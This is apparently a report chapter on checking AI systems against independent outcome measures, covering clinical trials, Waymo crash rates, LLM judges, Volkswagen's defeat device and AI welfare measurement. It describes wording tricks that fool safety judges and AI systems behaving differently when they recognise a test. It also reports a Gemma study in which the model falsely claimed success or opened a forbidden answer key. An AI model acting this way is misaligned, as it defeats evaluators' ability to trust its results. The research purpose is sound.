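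*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Most of the team worked for Penda or OpenAI. The effect was large by the tool's own standard. About 20% of visits in the AI group ended with an unresolved red warning, compared with 40% in the other group, where the tool generated warnings but clinicians couldn't see them. Independent physicians who read the notes from 5,666 visits found a smaller improvement, with 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, judged the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 22%.

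The physicians' ratings have two weaknesses. Pairs of physicians who read the same notes agreed only modestly on whether the notes contained an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The physicians also judged care from what the clinician wrote down, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better even if the patient gets the same treatment.

Penda phoned patients eight days later. In the AI group, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of the patient data was missing.

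A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed patients much more completely. It assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Staff who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost touch with only 90 of them. The main outcome was "treatment failure", which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and dying, but also judged errors such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

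| Result | Who or what decided it | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors (2025 study) | Physicians reading notes | 13% fewer | |
| Not feeling better after 8 days (2025 study) | Patients | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Appropriate treatment plan (2026 trial) | Physicians reading notes | 71% higher odds | |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (2026 trial) | Physicians reading follow-up reports | 2.2% | 2.0% |
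| Death or hospital admission (2026 trial) | A count of events | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Only the results that physicians judged from notes were statistically significant. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower. Adjustment matters because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The 95% interval for the adjusted result ran from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients recover better with the tool, but it did not rule out a useful benefit.

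The effect may be modest partly because clinicians often set the advice aside. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed it in only 20% of cases. The trial also tested only one older model, in a network with fairly high standards, and a newer model might do better. The one measurable saving was on antibiotics, which cost about $0.15 less per patient, while running the model cost $0.04.

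Deaths and hospital admissions are the hardest outcomes to dispute, but only 31 occurred among the 9,347 patients analysed. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

### From disengagements to crashes

Companies that develop self-driving cars first test them with a person behind the wheel. They count disengagements, which are the times when the person takes over or the software hands back control. California required companies testing there to report these counts every year, and people informally ranked the companies by miles per disengagement.

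The rate at which test drivers take over from self-driving software is a poor proxy for safety. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with equally good software. One tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 50 times. The other tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely, and they do so five times. The second company's rate is ten times lower, although it took more risks. A company can also lower its rate by testing on empty roads.

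Once the cars carry passengers without a driver, researchers can count crashes instead. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest such service in the US, and its *Safety Impact* page covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
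| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The figures cover every such crash in which the car hit something or was hit while driving, whoever was at fault.

The page updates a series of peer-reviewed studies, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reviews as part of its analysis of driverless-car crashes across all US operators. An early study of 7.1 million Waymo miles found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, close to the current 82%. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

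Without exposure, the same data can mislead. Waymo's rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is 48% lower than the human benchmark. Yet these collisions make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with an expected 17% for human drivers, so someone who saw only the shares might think Waymo's cars are unusually prone to them. The share is high because other types of crash are even further below the benchmark. For example, Waymo had 15 intersection crashes with injuries, compared with an expected 404. Raw totals also mislead because, as *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, operators with larger deployments naturally report more incidents.

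### Which human drivers?

A comparison of driverless cars with human drivers has to count the same kinds of crash for both. Driverless operators must report almost any contact that damages property, and 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. Human drivers seldom report such minor collisions to the police. Waymo's main comparisons therefore count crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment.

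Even then, people don't report some injury crashes to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for these, using a national estimate that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles rather than 3.77, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower rather than 82%. The correct adjustment may differ between cities, but no plausible value would remove Waymo's advantage. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

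The choice of location has a larger effect. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco driving with the Phoenix benchmark would lower the calculated reduction in injury crashes from 90% to 66%. Waymo therefore uses local police data, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

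The average for human drivers also includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic braking. Insurance records allow a tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

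Police reports and insurance claims are produced separately and have different gaps, and both show a large benefit. The evidence is strong for the city streets where Waymo drives. Quartz (2026) notes that the company mapped these roads in advance, so the results do not show how the cars would do on a rural highway.

### How many miles before deaths mean anything?

Americans suffer roughly 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, human drivers would have had about 3.6 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If r is the human death rate per mile, the chance that m miles pass without a death at that rate is

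P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

The chance that a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have no deaths falls to 5% when the expected number of deaths, rm, is about 3, which takes 224 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would therefore have reasonable evidence that it was safer than human drivers. A single death would raise the requirement to about 354 million miles, because a fleet only as safe as humans could plausibly have just one death in 224 million miles.

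Measuring a smaller advantage takes far longer. If a fleet's true death rate were half the human rate, it would need about 2 billion miles for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 14 billion. By then the company would have changed its software many times, so the early miles would come from versions no longer in use.

The national rate is also the wrong baseline, because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives 58 expected events instead of three or four. This makes serious injury a surrogate for death, which is plausible because many of the same crashes cause both. But a rare software fault that caused unusually deadly crashes could go unnoticed for a long time.

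### Saved energy has no meter

A meter records how much energy a building uses, but not how much it would have used without new controls, so every claim of savings depends on a baseline. Suppose a building used 100,000 kWh last summer and 90,000 kWh this summer with new AI controls. The saving looks like 10%. But if this summer was cooler and the building would have used 92,000 kWh with the old controls, the saving was about 2%.

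Random assignment can supply the baseline. *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reported two experiments in which a random group of households received smart thermostats. Engineering models had predicted substantial savings, but 18 months of electricity and gas readings provided little evidence that the thermostats saved energy. The predictions depended on people leaving the efficient settings alone. The thermostats' records showed that people's adjustments cancelled out much of the saving, so the software could have chosen efficient settings every time without lowering the bill.

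Results have been better in industrial cooling, where people have fewer chances to intervene. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials in which AI from Google and DeepMind ran the cooling systems at two commercial sites and reduced those systems' energy use by about 9% at one and 13% at the other. If cooling took a fifth of a site's electricity, a 13% saving would lower the site's total use by 2.6%.

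### More code than software

Software companies often measure AI's benefit by activity, such as how much code developers write. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) that also measured releases and downloads. In the study, AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At those rates, each release would involve about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before.

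Possible reasons are that code still needs review and testing, and that developers are putting more into each release or writing code that nobody needed. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of value, because companies use a great deal of software that the public never downloads, and people don't have more time for new programs just because more exist. Still, a company would be badly wrong to expect 180% more useful software because its developers produced 180% more code.

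Developers' own impressions can be even less reliable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. It randomly assigned each of 246 tasks to either allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks with AI took 19% longer.

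That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to programmers who already knew their code well. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and others withheld the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. METR still timed the tasks and used random assignment, but the tasks were no longer typical. As people come to depend on a system, researchers may find it harder to observe what they would do without it.

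### Harms too rare or severe to wait for

Some possible harms of AI, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or the release of an engineered virus, would be too severe to wait for and count. Developers and regulators instead use risk models, which break such an event into steps and estimate the probability of each. An insurer can compare a flood risk model with decades of flood records. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and that the models are meant to help prevent the events that would validate them.

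One proposal, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, is partial validation, which means testing individual pieces of a model. Suppose a model assumes that an AI assistant raises a novice's chance of completing one stage of a cyberattack from 10% to 30%. Researchers can give the assistant to a random half of a group of novices, have the whole group attempt that stage as an exercise in a closed environment, and compare the results with the assumption. If the assistant raises success only to 15%, the modellers should lower their estimate. They need to compare the results with the model before adding them to it, because afterwards the model would agree with them automatically.

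Modellers can also run checks that need no new events. In a sensitivity analysis, they vary each input and see how much the final estimate changes. Errors in an input that barely affects the estimate matter little, but an input that changes it tenfold deserves its own study. Modellers can also check whether the model ranks the inputs in the same order of importance when it uses different experts' estimates. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass these tests and still misrepresent the risk. They also recommend recording the evidence behind each assumption, so that modellers know what to revisit when a more capable AI system or a new kind of attack appears.

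Partial validation can also mislead because the steps may not be independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and experiments confirm that an attacker with AI has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. But an AI system that helps with one step probably helps with the others. If each attacker completes either all five steps or none, the chance is 50%, which is 16 times as high, even though the estimate for each step was correct. Most current models assume independence, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs to check for dependence. Testing the same people on several steps in a row would therefore be more informative than testing each step separately, but it would not measure how often anyone will try such an attack or how well the defenders will respond.

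## What makes an outside measure independent?

An outside measure is a useful check only if it would look bad when the score is wrong. Data can come from outside a system's development and still fail to do this. Police reports, for example, are a weak check on arrest records because the police produce both. A measure's independence depends on four conditions:

- Nobody used the measure, or a close copy of it, to train the system.
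- Its errors have different causes from the score's errors.
- The system cannot change the reading except by changing the outcome.
- The people who take the reading do not gain if the system passes.

A measure can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and most real measures meet each one only partly.

### Reused tests, shared errors and paid auditors

Developers often use language models to judge other models' answers. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how these judges now also help train the models. If the same judge both trains an assistant and grades it afterwards, a high grade mainly shows that the training worked as intended. Published tests can also get into the training data by accident. Several studies have found that leading models had memorised popular benchmarks, although nobody had thoroughly measured how much this inflates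 AI judges' results.

Two measures can share an error even if they come from different organisations. Suppose a company calculates the crash rate of its delivery robots, and an insurer calculates their claim rate. The crashes and claims come from separate records, but both rates use the company's mileage figure. If that figure is 20% too high, both rates will be about 17% too low, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, recommends defining the outcome separately from the score and checking whether the two share any arithmetic. The paper also proposes an index of friction between agents who share a decision. In simulations that followed that recommendation, the index predicted the outcome less well than a simpler model that treated the index's components separately.

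Evaluators who gain from a pass may report one regardless of what they measure. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who checked their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. For some of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019), a report on the same two-year experiment.

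Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants falsely passed. The more honest readings also led plants to pollute less. The experiment changed both who chose the auditors and how they were paid, so it does not show which mattered more. AI developers who choose and pay their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest. A cluster of results just inside a limit is one warning sign, and an outsider can spot it without taking new measurements.

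### The car that recognised its test

A system may be able to influence even a physical measurement. US regulators limit how much nitrogen oxide, a harmful air pollutant, a car may emit. Certification relies on a laboratory test, usually run by the manufacturer, that measures exhaust while the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in some of its diesel cars that detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test.

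According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 such vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016. In normal driving, they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. The laboratory instruments accurately measured exhaust that was clean during the test, so better instruments or more repetitions would have given the same misleading result. The regulators' routine checks had not revealed the problem.

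Researchers at West Virginia University exposed it by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired them to study three diesel cars. They put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five routes in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. In the laboratory, the first had emitted about half the limit and the second just over a third. The third car mostly met the limit on the road, but exceeded it about tenfold on a hilly rural route.

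Some of the gap could have had innocent causes. Hills raised emissions, and the second car fell below the limit on stretches of flat highway at a steady speed. But the researchers found no fault codes in any of the cars. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. The third car used the same type of exhaust treatment as the second, so the technology could produce much better results.

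Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers and limited their conclusions to the three cars. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst performers as Volkswagens. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. The EPA added screening for such software to its checks.

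A gap between test and road results does not prove that a manufacturer cheated. In July 2026 a judge at London's High Court largely ruled in favour of several other carmakers accused of using "defeat devices". She held that the term covers only devices meant to make the emission controls work differently when they detect the test, according to Dawn's *Carmakers win first round in lawsuits over diesel emissions* (2026). Intent matters much less for validation than for liability, because a laboratory result far below road emissions is a poor guide to air quality whatever the reason for the gap.

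Capable AI systems may also alter readings or behave differently when they detect a test. As with the cars, measuring outcomes in ordinary use is a stronger check than repeating a test the system can recognise.

### AI systems that grade AI systems

Judge models are fast and cheap, and benchmarks such as ImpactBench depend on them. Developers usually validate a judge by showing that its scores correlate with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that this correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the human ratings may be inconsistent and the judge's scores may measure something different.

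SummEval is a set of summaries that people rated for qualities such as fluency. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored them from 1 to 5. Later studies used the set to validate AI judges but changed the task. One used a scale of 1 to 3, another used 1 to 100, and another asked which of two summaries was better. Some also changed the definition of fluency or left it out. A high correlation in such a study shows that the judge and the people agree on something, but not that they agree on fluency. Other research has found that AI judges confuse separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance, and rely on their own interpretations instead of the instructions.

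Judges are also easy to mislead. Chehbouni and colleagues cite an experiment in which small changes in wording made safety judges classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. In another, adding an apology to an unsafe prompt could make a judge classify it as harmless. A chatbot trained to satisfy such a judge could learn to apologise without becoming any safer.

Language models used as judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. The bias can get worse when the judge is closely related to the model that produced the evaluated model's training data, a problem called preference leakage. Suppose a company's assistant deserves an average score of 7.0 and a rival's deserves 7.3. If the company's judge adds 0.5 points to answers from its own family, the company's assistant will win 7.5 to 7.3. Testing on more questions won't remove the bias and will make the company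 more confident in the wrong result.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* is a critical review of selected studies, so it doesn't estimate how often judges are wrong in practice. It also doesn't call for developers to abandon judges, which could make longer and more realistic tests affordable and spare people from reading traumatic material. A developer can reduce the risks by using a judge that comes from an unrelated company and wasn't used in training. It can also ask people to grade a random sample of answers without telling them which model wrote each one. If the gap between the judge's grades and theirs varies between models, the ranking is unreliable.

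### Can anyone measure the welfare of an AI model?

Researchers can compare even a badly biased judge with human readers. Claims about the welfare of AI models are much harder to check from outside. Welfare here means whether things can go well or badly for the models themselves in a way that matters morally. Some companies already act on this possibility. Anthropic, for example, lets some of its Claude models end distressing conversations, and has promised to interview its models before retiring them and publish the answers.

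Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Welfare Is Bullshit*, argue that current measures of model welfare have no reliable connection to the truth. They take no position on whether AI systems could have experiences. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can observe a model's welfare directly, so researchers rely on indicators, such as what the model writes about itself or patterns in its internal activity.
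2. Developers shape the model, and training can raise or lower any of these indicators.
3. Developers and researchers also choose the indicators. A model may do well on a set that includes self-reports and badly on one that requires a response to bodily injury.
4. Agreement between indicators is weak evidence, because the same training shapes all of them.
5. If the measurement is wrong, nothing else has to go wrong as a result, so no outside failure reveals the error.
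6. Welfare scores should therefore not decide whether a company may release a model or whether outsiders may audit it.

The word in the title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true.

There is good evidence that training can change the indicators. In one experiment that Xiao and colleagues cite, researchers trained a leading model on about 600 questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. Its stated preferences then shifted on 20 subjects that the training had not mentioned, including shutdown and the privacy of its thoughts. Instructing the model to adopt this view, without the extra training, had similar effects.

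Agreement between indicators is less convincing for a model than for a person. A person can lie on a questionnaire but cannot also change their hormones and brain activity to match the lie, so agreement between these measures is good evidence. Training, however, can change all of a model's indicators at once. In their conference slides, Xiao and colleagues describe the problem with people as one of access, because another person's feelings are hidden, and the problem with models as one of identification, because the same evidence would fit different inner states. Still, developers may not have shaped a given indicator, and one that nobody has trained on, directly or indirectly, would be some evidence.

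Xiao and colleagues contrast welfare with other goals, where failures outside the system lead people to correct the error. Michigan, for example, used an algorithm that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of unemployment fraud, and a lawsuit forced the state to change it. But this kind of correction is less dependable than they suggest. The health-cost algorithm put sicker Black patients behind healthier white ones, and no failure forced its users to notice. Blood tests could still reveal that error once somebody looked, whereas a model's welfare has no obvious equivalent test.

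The argument is a strong case against using welfare scores to approve or block releases. Xiao and colleagues also recommend that funders not make the subject a priority, but the argument supports this less well. If no measure can detect suffering in a model, none can rule it out either, and the lack of a test may be a reason to look for one.

### A reply based on behaviour

In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (October 2026), Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues reply that researchers can study a narrower idea, which they call functional welfare. They define it as a model's welfare-like behaviour and dispositions, insofar as these vary with how well the model represents itself as doing at its goals. They make no claim about feelings. Functional welfare in this sense exists only to the extent that it helps explain what the model does, so researchers can use the model's behaviour to show that a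 measurement is wrong.

They propose three tests:

- Convergence: do several different indicators move together?
- Projection: does the state predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it?
- Identical histories: if training appears to improve the state, do the trained and original models still differ when they continue exactly the same conversation?

The last test checks whether training did more than make a model write more calmly. A model reads its own earlier replies, so calmer replies could by themselves produce calmer internal activity.

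Jhaveri and colleagues tried the tests on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. In most of the conversations, the user repeatedly rejected the model's answers. A matched conversation had the same task without the rejection. Another AI model scored the frustration in the last reply from 0 to 10.

| Setting | Rejections | Average frustration | In matched conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible puzzles | 7 | 5.83 | 3.08 |
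| Ordinary requests | 4 | 4.58 | 0.33 |
| A dismissive user who keeps changing the goal | 7 | 3.17 | 1.00 |
| A distressed user in crisis | 0 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The model partly passed the convergence test. Every kind of indicator moved towards distress, but the worst setting differed between indicators. The frustration score and a frustration probe, which reads the model's internal activity, both peaked on ordinary requests. The model's own questionnaire answers were most negative with the dismissive user. On the impossible puzzles, the replies sounded very frustrated, but the probe's reading barely changed.

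It also partly passed the projection test. In new scenarios, the researchers gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by claiming to have solved an impossible puzzle or opening a forbidden answer key. The model misbehaved 65% of the time after seven rejections and 49% of the time after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from opening the answer key. Probe readings taken just before each opportunity helped predict what the model did. A reading one standard deviation higher was associated with about 31% higher odds of misbehaviour, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%. The frustration score did not predict misbehaviour.

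Rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, so the effect did not carry over to a very different task. Artificially strengthening the internal pattern for desperation did not increase misbehaviour. The pattern was strengthened only slightly, so this is only weak evidence that it does not cause misbehaviour.

Gemma passed the test of identical histories. One version, trained on its own correct mathematics solutions and some examples of finding mistakes, misbehaved 48% of the time when it continued the original model's rejected conversations, compared with 65% for the original model. But its misbehaviour fell by about as much after neutral conversations, so the training may have made the model better at following rules, regardless of its functional welfare. Only two of the five training methods reduced the extra misbehaviour that followed rejection, and both made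 the model worse at correcting errors.

The study covered one model, with 12 scenarios for each setting in the table. The researchers checked the AI judge of frustration against a second AI review rather than against people, so the two could make the same mistakes.

### Does predicting behaviour validate a claim about welfare?

If a probe predicts when a model will break rules, developers can use it as a warning signal whether or not it measures welfare. As with the test that predicted sweating palms, a claim about what it measures needs more evidence. Instead of a welfare-like state, the frustration probe could be detecting that the model has concluded, after seven rejections, that no honest approach would work. The model may also be imitating how frustrated people behave in its training text.

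Xiao and colleagues anticipated the argument from behaviour. They reply that harmful behaviour shows what a design choice leads to, and that developers could retrain the same system to have the state without acting on it. Similarly, a paralysing drug stops a patient from flinching without removing the pain. The patient can report the pain afterwards, but a model's later report would come from the same trained system as its behaviour.

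Jhaveri and colleagues can be right that functional welfare is measurable even if Xiao and colleagues are right that nobody can yet validate a measure of welfare in the moral sense, because these are different constructs. If training changes all the indicators together, Jhaveri and colleagues count this as a real change in functional welfare. That makes sense for predicting misbehaviour, but it leaves open whether the model is actually better off.

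### When the wording changes the answer

A less demanding check is whether different ways of asking a model about its preferences give the same result. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) tested this in August with eight models and 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, repetitive work and losing memory between conversations. Each model was given five kinds of question, or instruments, five times each. One asked it to choose between two outcomes, and another asked it to predict its own choice. Two offered points for accepting an outcome that gradually became more severe, with the severity described in numbers in one and in words in the other. The last asked for an exchange rate between outcomes.

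Hung then separated the part of each model's distinctive preferences that stayed the same across instruments from the part that changed with them. The shares are

changed / (changed + stable) = 0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) ≈ 87.6%

Only 12.4% stayed the same. In simulated data where the instruments had no effect, an average of 27.8% changed by chance, and the share that changed exceeded 36.5% in only one simulation in 20. In the real data, that share was still at least 78% after removing any one instrument or model.

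Similar instruments agreed with each other. Actual and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and the two questions about increasing severity correlated at 0.86. But choices correlated at only 0.01 with the severity question that used numbers and at −0.29 with the one that used words. Campbell and Fiske warned about this pattern, in which agreement comes from the method. Hung had to write part of the word version for this study, so a mistake there could explain the negative correlation.

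Some preferences were much more consistent than others. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, differences in the models' attitudes scored 0.89 for human oversight and 0.77 for criticism, but zero for deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), losing memory and leaving a distressing conversation. These last three subjects bear most directly on what companies have promised their models. To measure a model's whole set of preferences with a reliability of 0.80, researchers would need about 38 instruments.

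The 87.6% figure describes only differences between models' stated preferences, so if all the models dislike shutdown equally, that does not count towards it. The calculation also covers only five models, because Claude, Llama and Hermes gave too many unusable answers. Claude refused 18.4% of the questions, so the result does not directly cover the models that Anthropic has promised to interview.

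Xiao and colleagues worried that training could make several welfare indicators agree for the wrong reason, but in this study the measures of preference mostly did not agree. Until they do, researchers who interview a model should report the exact questions and repeat the interview with very different ones.

### Who is placed to check?

Developers have the most to gain from a good result, but outsiders usually have less access to the system. In a remote-access audit, such as the journalists' tests of Smart Check, the owner runs an outsider's tests. This protects privacy, but the owner still controls the data and how the tests are run. An auditor could include some records with known results to catch mistakes, though this would not reveal records that the owner had left out.

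Outside researchers are in a stronger position when they can collect outcome data themselves. The West Virginia team needed only cars, instruments and public roads, not Volkswagen's data. Researchers can similarly recruit chatbot users and follow them for months without the company's logs. Organisations that use a system may also hold outcome data. The University of Michigan, for example, tested Epic's sepsis model on records of its own hospital stays. A hospital has good reason to find out whether an alert works, but the managers who bought it may be reluctant to learn that it doesn't.

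Companies may have reasons to limit auditors' access to their models. Xiao and colleagues warn that a company could refuse an audit on the grounds that probing a model harms its welfare. They don't claim that companies already do this, but they recommend that regulators reject such arguments in advance. Payment also affects independence, so AI developers could pay into a common fund and have someone else choose the auditor, as in the Gujarat arrangement.

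The European Union's AI Act assigns monitoring mainly to the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Providers of high-risk systems must collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime and report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

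This monitoring can use data from real use, which makes it harder for a system to pass by behaving well only during a test. But the provider still collects and interprets the data, and it gains from a good result. Authorities can demand documents and investigate, but the independence of their check depends largely on whether they compare the provider's figures with records it did not produce. An ordinary chatbot advertised as good for wellbeing would usually fall outside the high-risk categories, so these rules would not require its maker to find out how its users were doing months later.

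## Can a measure of system health replace the designer's objective?

Even an independent auditor has to know what to measure, and the answer usually comes from the designer's stated goal. One proposal would remove that dependence. It would judge AI systems by system health, a summary of how well a whole system functions and recovers from shocks, using physical metrics such as downtime, recovery time and energy use. The argument runs as follows:

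1. Designers decide what names such as "wellbeing" mean.
2. Physical quantities do not depend on anyone's choice.
3. Stability, resilience and resource use are physical quantities.
4. A system that does well on them is working well.
5. People should therefore judge systems by these measurements instead of by the designer's objective.

The argument has some force, because a company that chooses both the name of a goal and its score can make almost any product look successful. But researchers can test the score against other measures, which limits this freedom. If a company defined wellbeing as minutes spent in its app, researchers could compare those minutes with results from established wellbeing questionnaires and find that app time measures something else. Physical metrics also leave room for choice, because someone has to decide which quantities to measure.

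Ecologists have argued since the early 1990s about the two harder questions that remain: whether resilience is a physical quantity like energy use, and whether a resilient system is a good one.

### An index of ecosystem health

Costanza (2012), in *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, restates an index that he first proposed in 1992:

H = V × O × R

V is vigour, the system's level of activity, such as plant growth in a lake or national output in an economy. O is organisation, a score from 0 to 1 for the diversity of the system's parts and the connections between them. R is resilience, a score from 0 to 1 for how much stress the system can take without flipping into a different state and how quickly it recovers. Costanza intends the definition to cover all complex systems, from cells to economies.

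Suppose a clear lake has a vigour of 100, an organisation of 0.8 and a resilience of 0.7, so its health is 56. Fertiliser then washes in from farms and algae multiply. Vigour doubles to 200, but organisation falls to 0.6 and resilience to 0.4, so health falls to 48 even though the lake is more active.

That result depends on how heavily the formula weights resilience. If an ecologist used the square root of R, the clear lake would score 67 and the polluted one 76. Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, define a healthy ecosystem as a sustainable one, so an ecologist could choose between the formulas by testing which better predicts how long ecosystems last. But Costanza points out that people know whether a system was sustainable only afterwards. An index of health is therefore a surrogate for survival and needs validation like any other surrogate.

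Even a validated health index would not show that a state is worth preserving. Lackey (2001), in *Values, Policy, and Ecosystem Health*, objects that calling an ecosystem "healthy" involves a hidden preference about which state is good. If a farmer drains a wetland to grow corn, either the wetland or the cornfield could count as healthy, depending on what society wants from the land. Lackey worries that officials will present their own preferences as science, and he would rather they drop the word and say exactly what they propose to do.

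Costanza accepts that health depends on social goals. He gives the example of Australia, where Aboriginal people may have replaced closed woodland with open woodland that burned regularly and lasted for 10,000 years. Science alone cannot determine which type of woodland a restoration project should aim for. Costanza considers this dependence on goals an advantage of the concept, because environmental decisions always involve some goal. Costanza (2001), writing in the same journal issue as Lackey, adds that values enter before any scientific analysis begins. Costanza and Lackey disagree about whether the word "health" is useful, but neither thinks that an index can supply the goal.

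A better reply to Lackey comes from philosophy. *Ecosystem Health* argues that an ecosystem can have a good of its own even though people decide how to define the ecosystem. The philosopher Nelson likewise defends the idea that health can be both a description and a value judgment. Animals plausibly have a good of their own, since a broken leg is bad for a dog whatever its owner wants. It is much less clear that a welfare program or a chatbot service does, and even if it does, people need not promote it, just as they need not promote the health of a tapeworm.

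### Resilience of what, to what?

Carpenter, Walker and colleagues (2001), in *From Metaphor to Measurement*, argue that researchers can measure resilience only after they specify which state of a system they mean and which disturbances it should withstand. They use lakes as an example. In a clear lake, iron compounds in the sediment hold phosphorus, a nutrient that feeds algae. If phosphorus in the water rises too far, decaying algae use up the oxygen near the bottom. The iron compounds then release their phosphorus, which feeds more algae and keeps the lake murky.

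Carpenter and colleagues measure the resilience of a lake's clear state as the distance between its phosphorus level and the tipping point. Suppose a lake has 20 micrograms of phosphorus per litre when clear and 120 when murky, with a tipping point at 50. The clear state can absorb a rise of 30, while the murky state can absorb a fall of 70. A manager who wanted only the most resilient lake would choose the murky one. Carpenter and colleagues note that polluted water supplies and dictatorships can also be highly resilient.

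The answer also depends on the period and area chosen. Iron axes probably helped early farming societies survive by letting them clear forest and grow more food, until they had cleared so much that the soil could no longer recover. A region may get through a drought only because the rest of the country sends supplies. Resilience can therefore be measured, but only after someone has made these choices. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Assessing resilience* (2015) also warns that many attempts to measure resilience have little relationship to it.

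### A healthy system that turns people away

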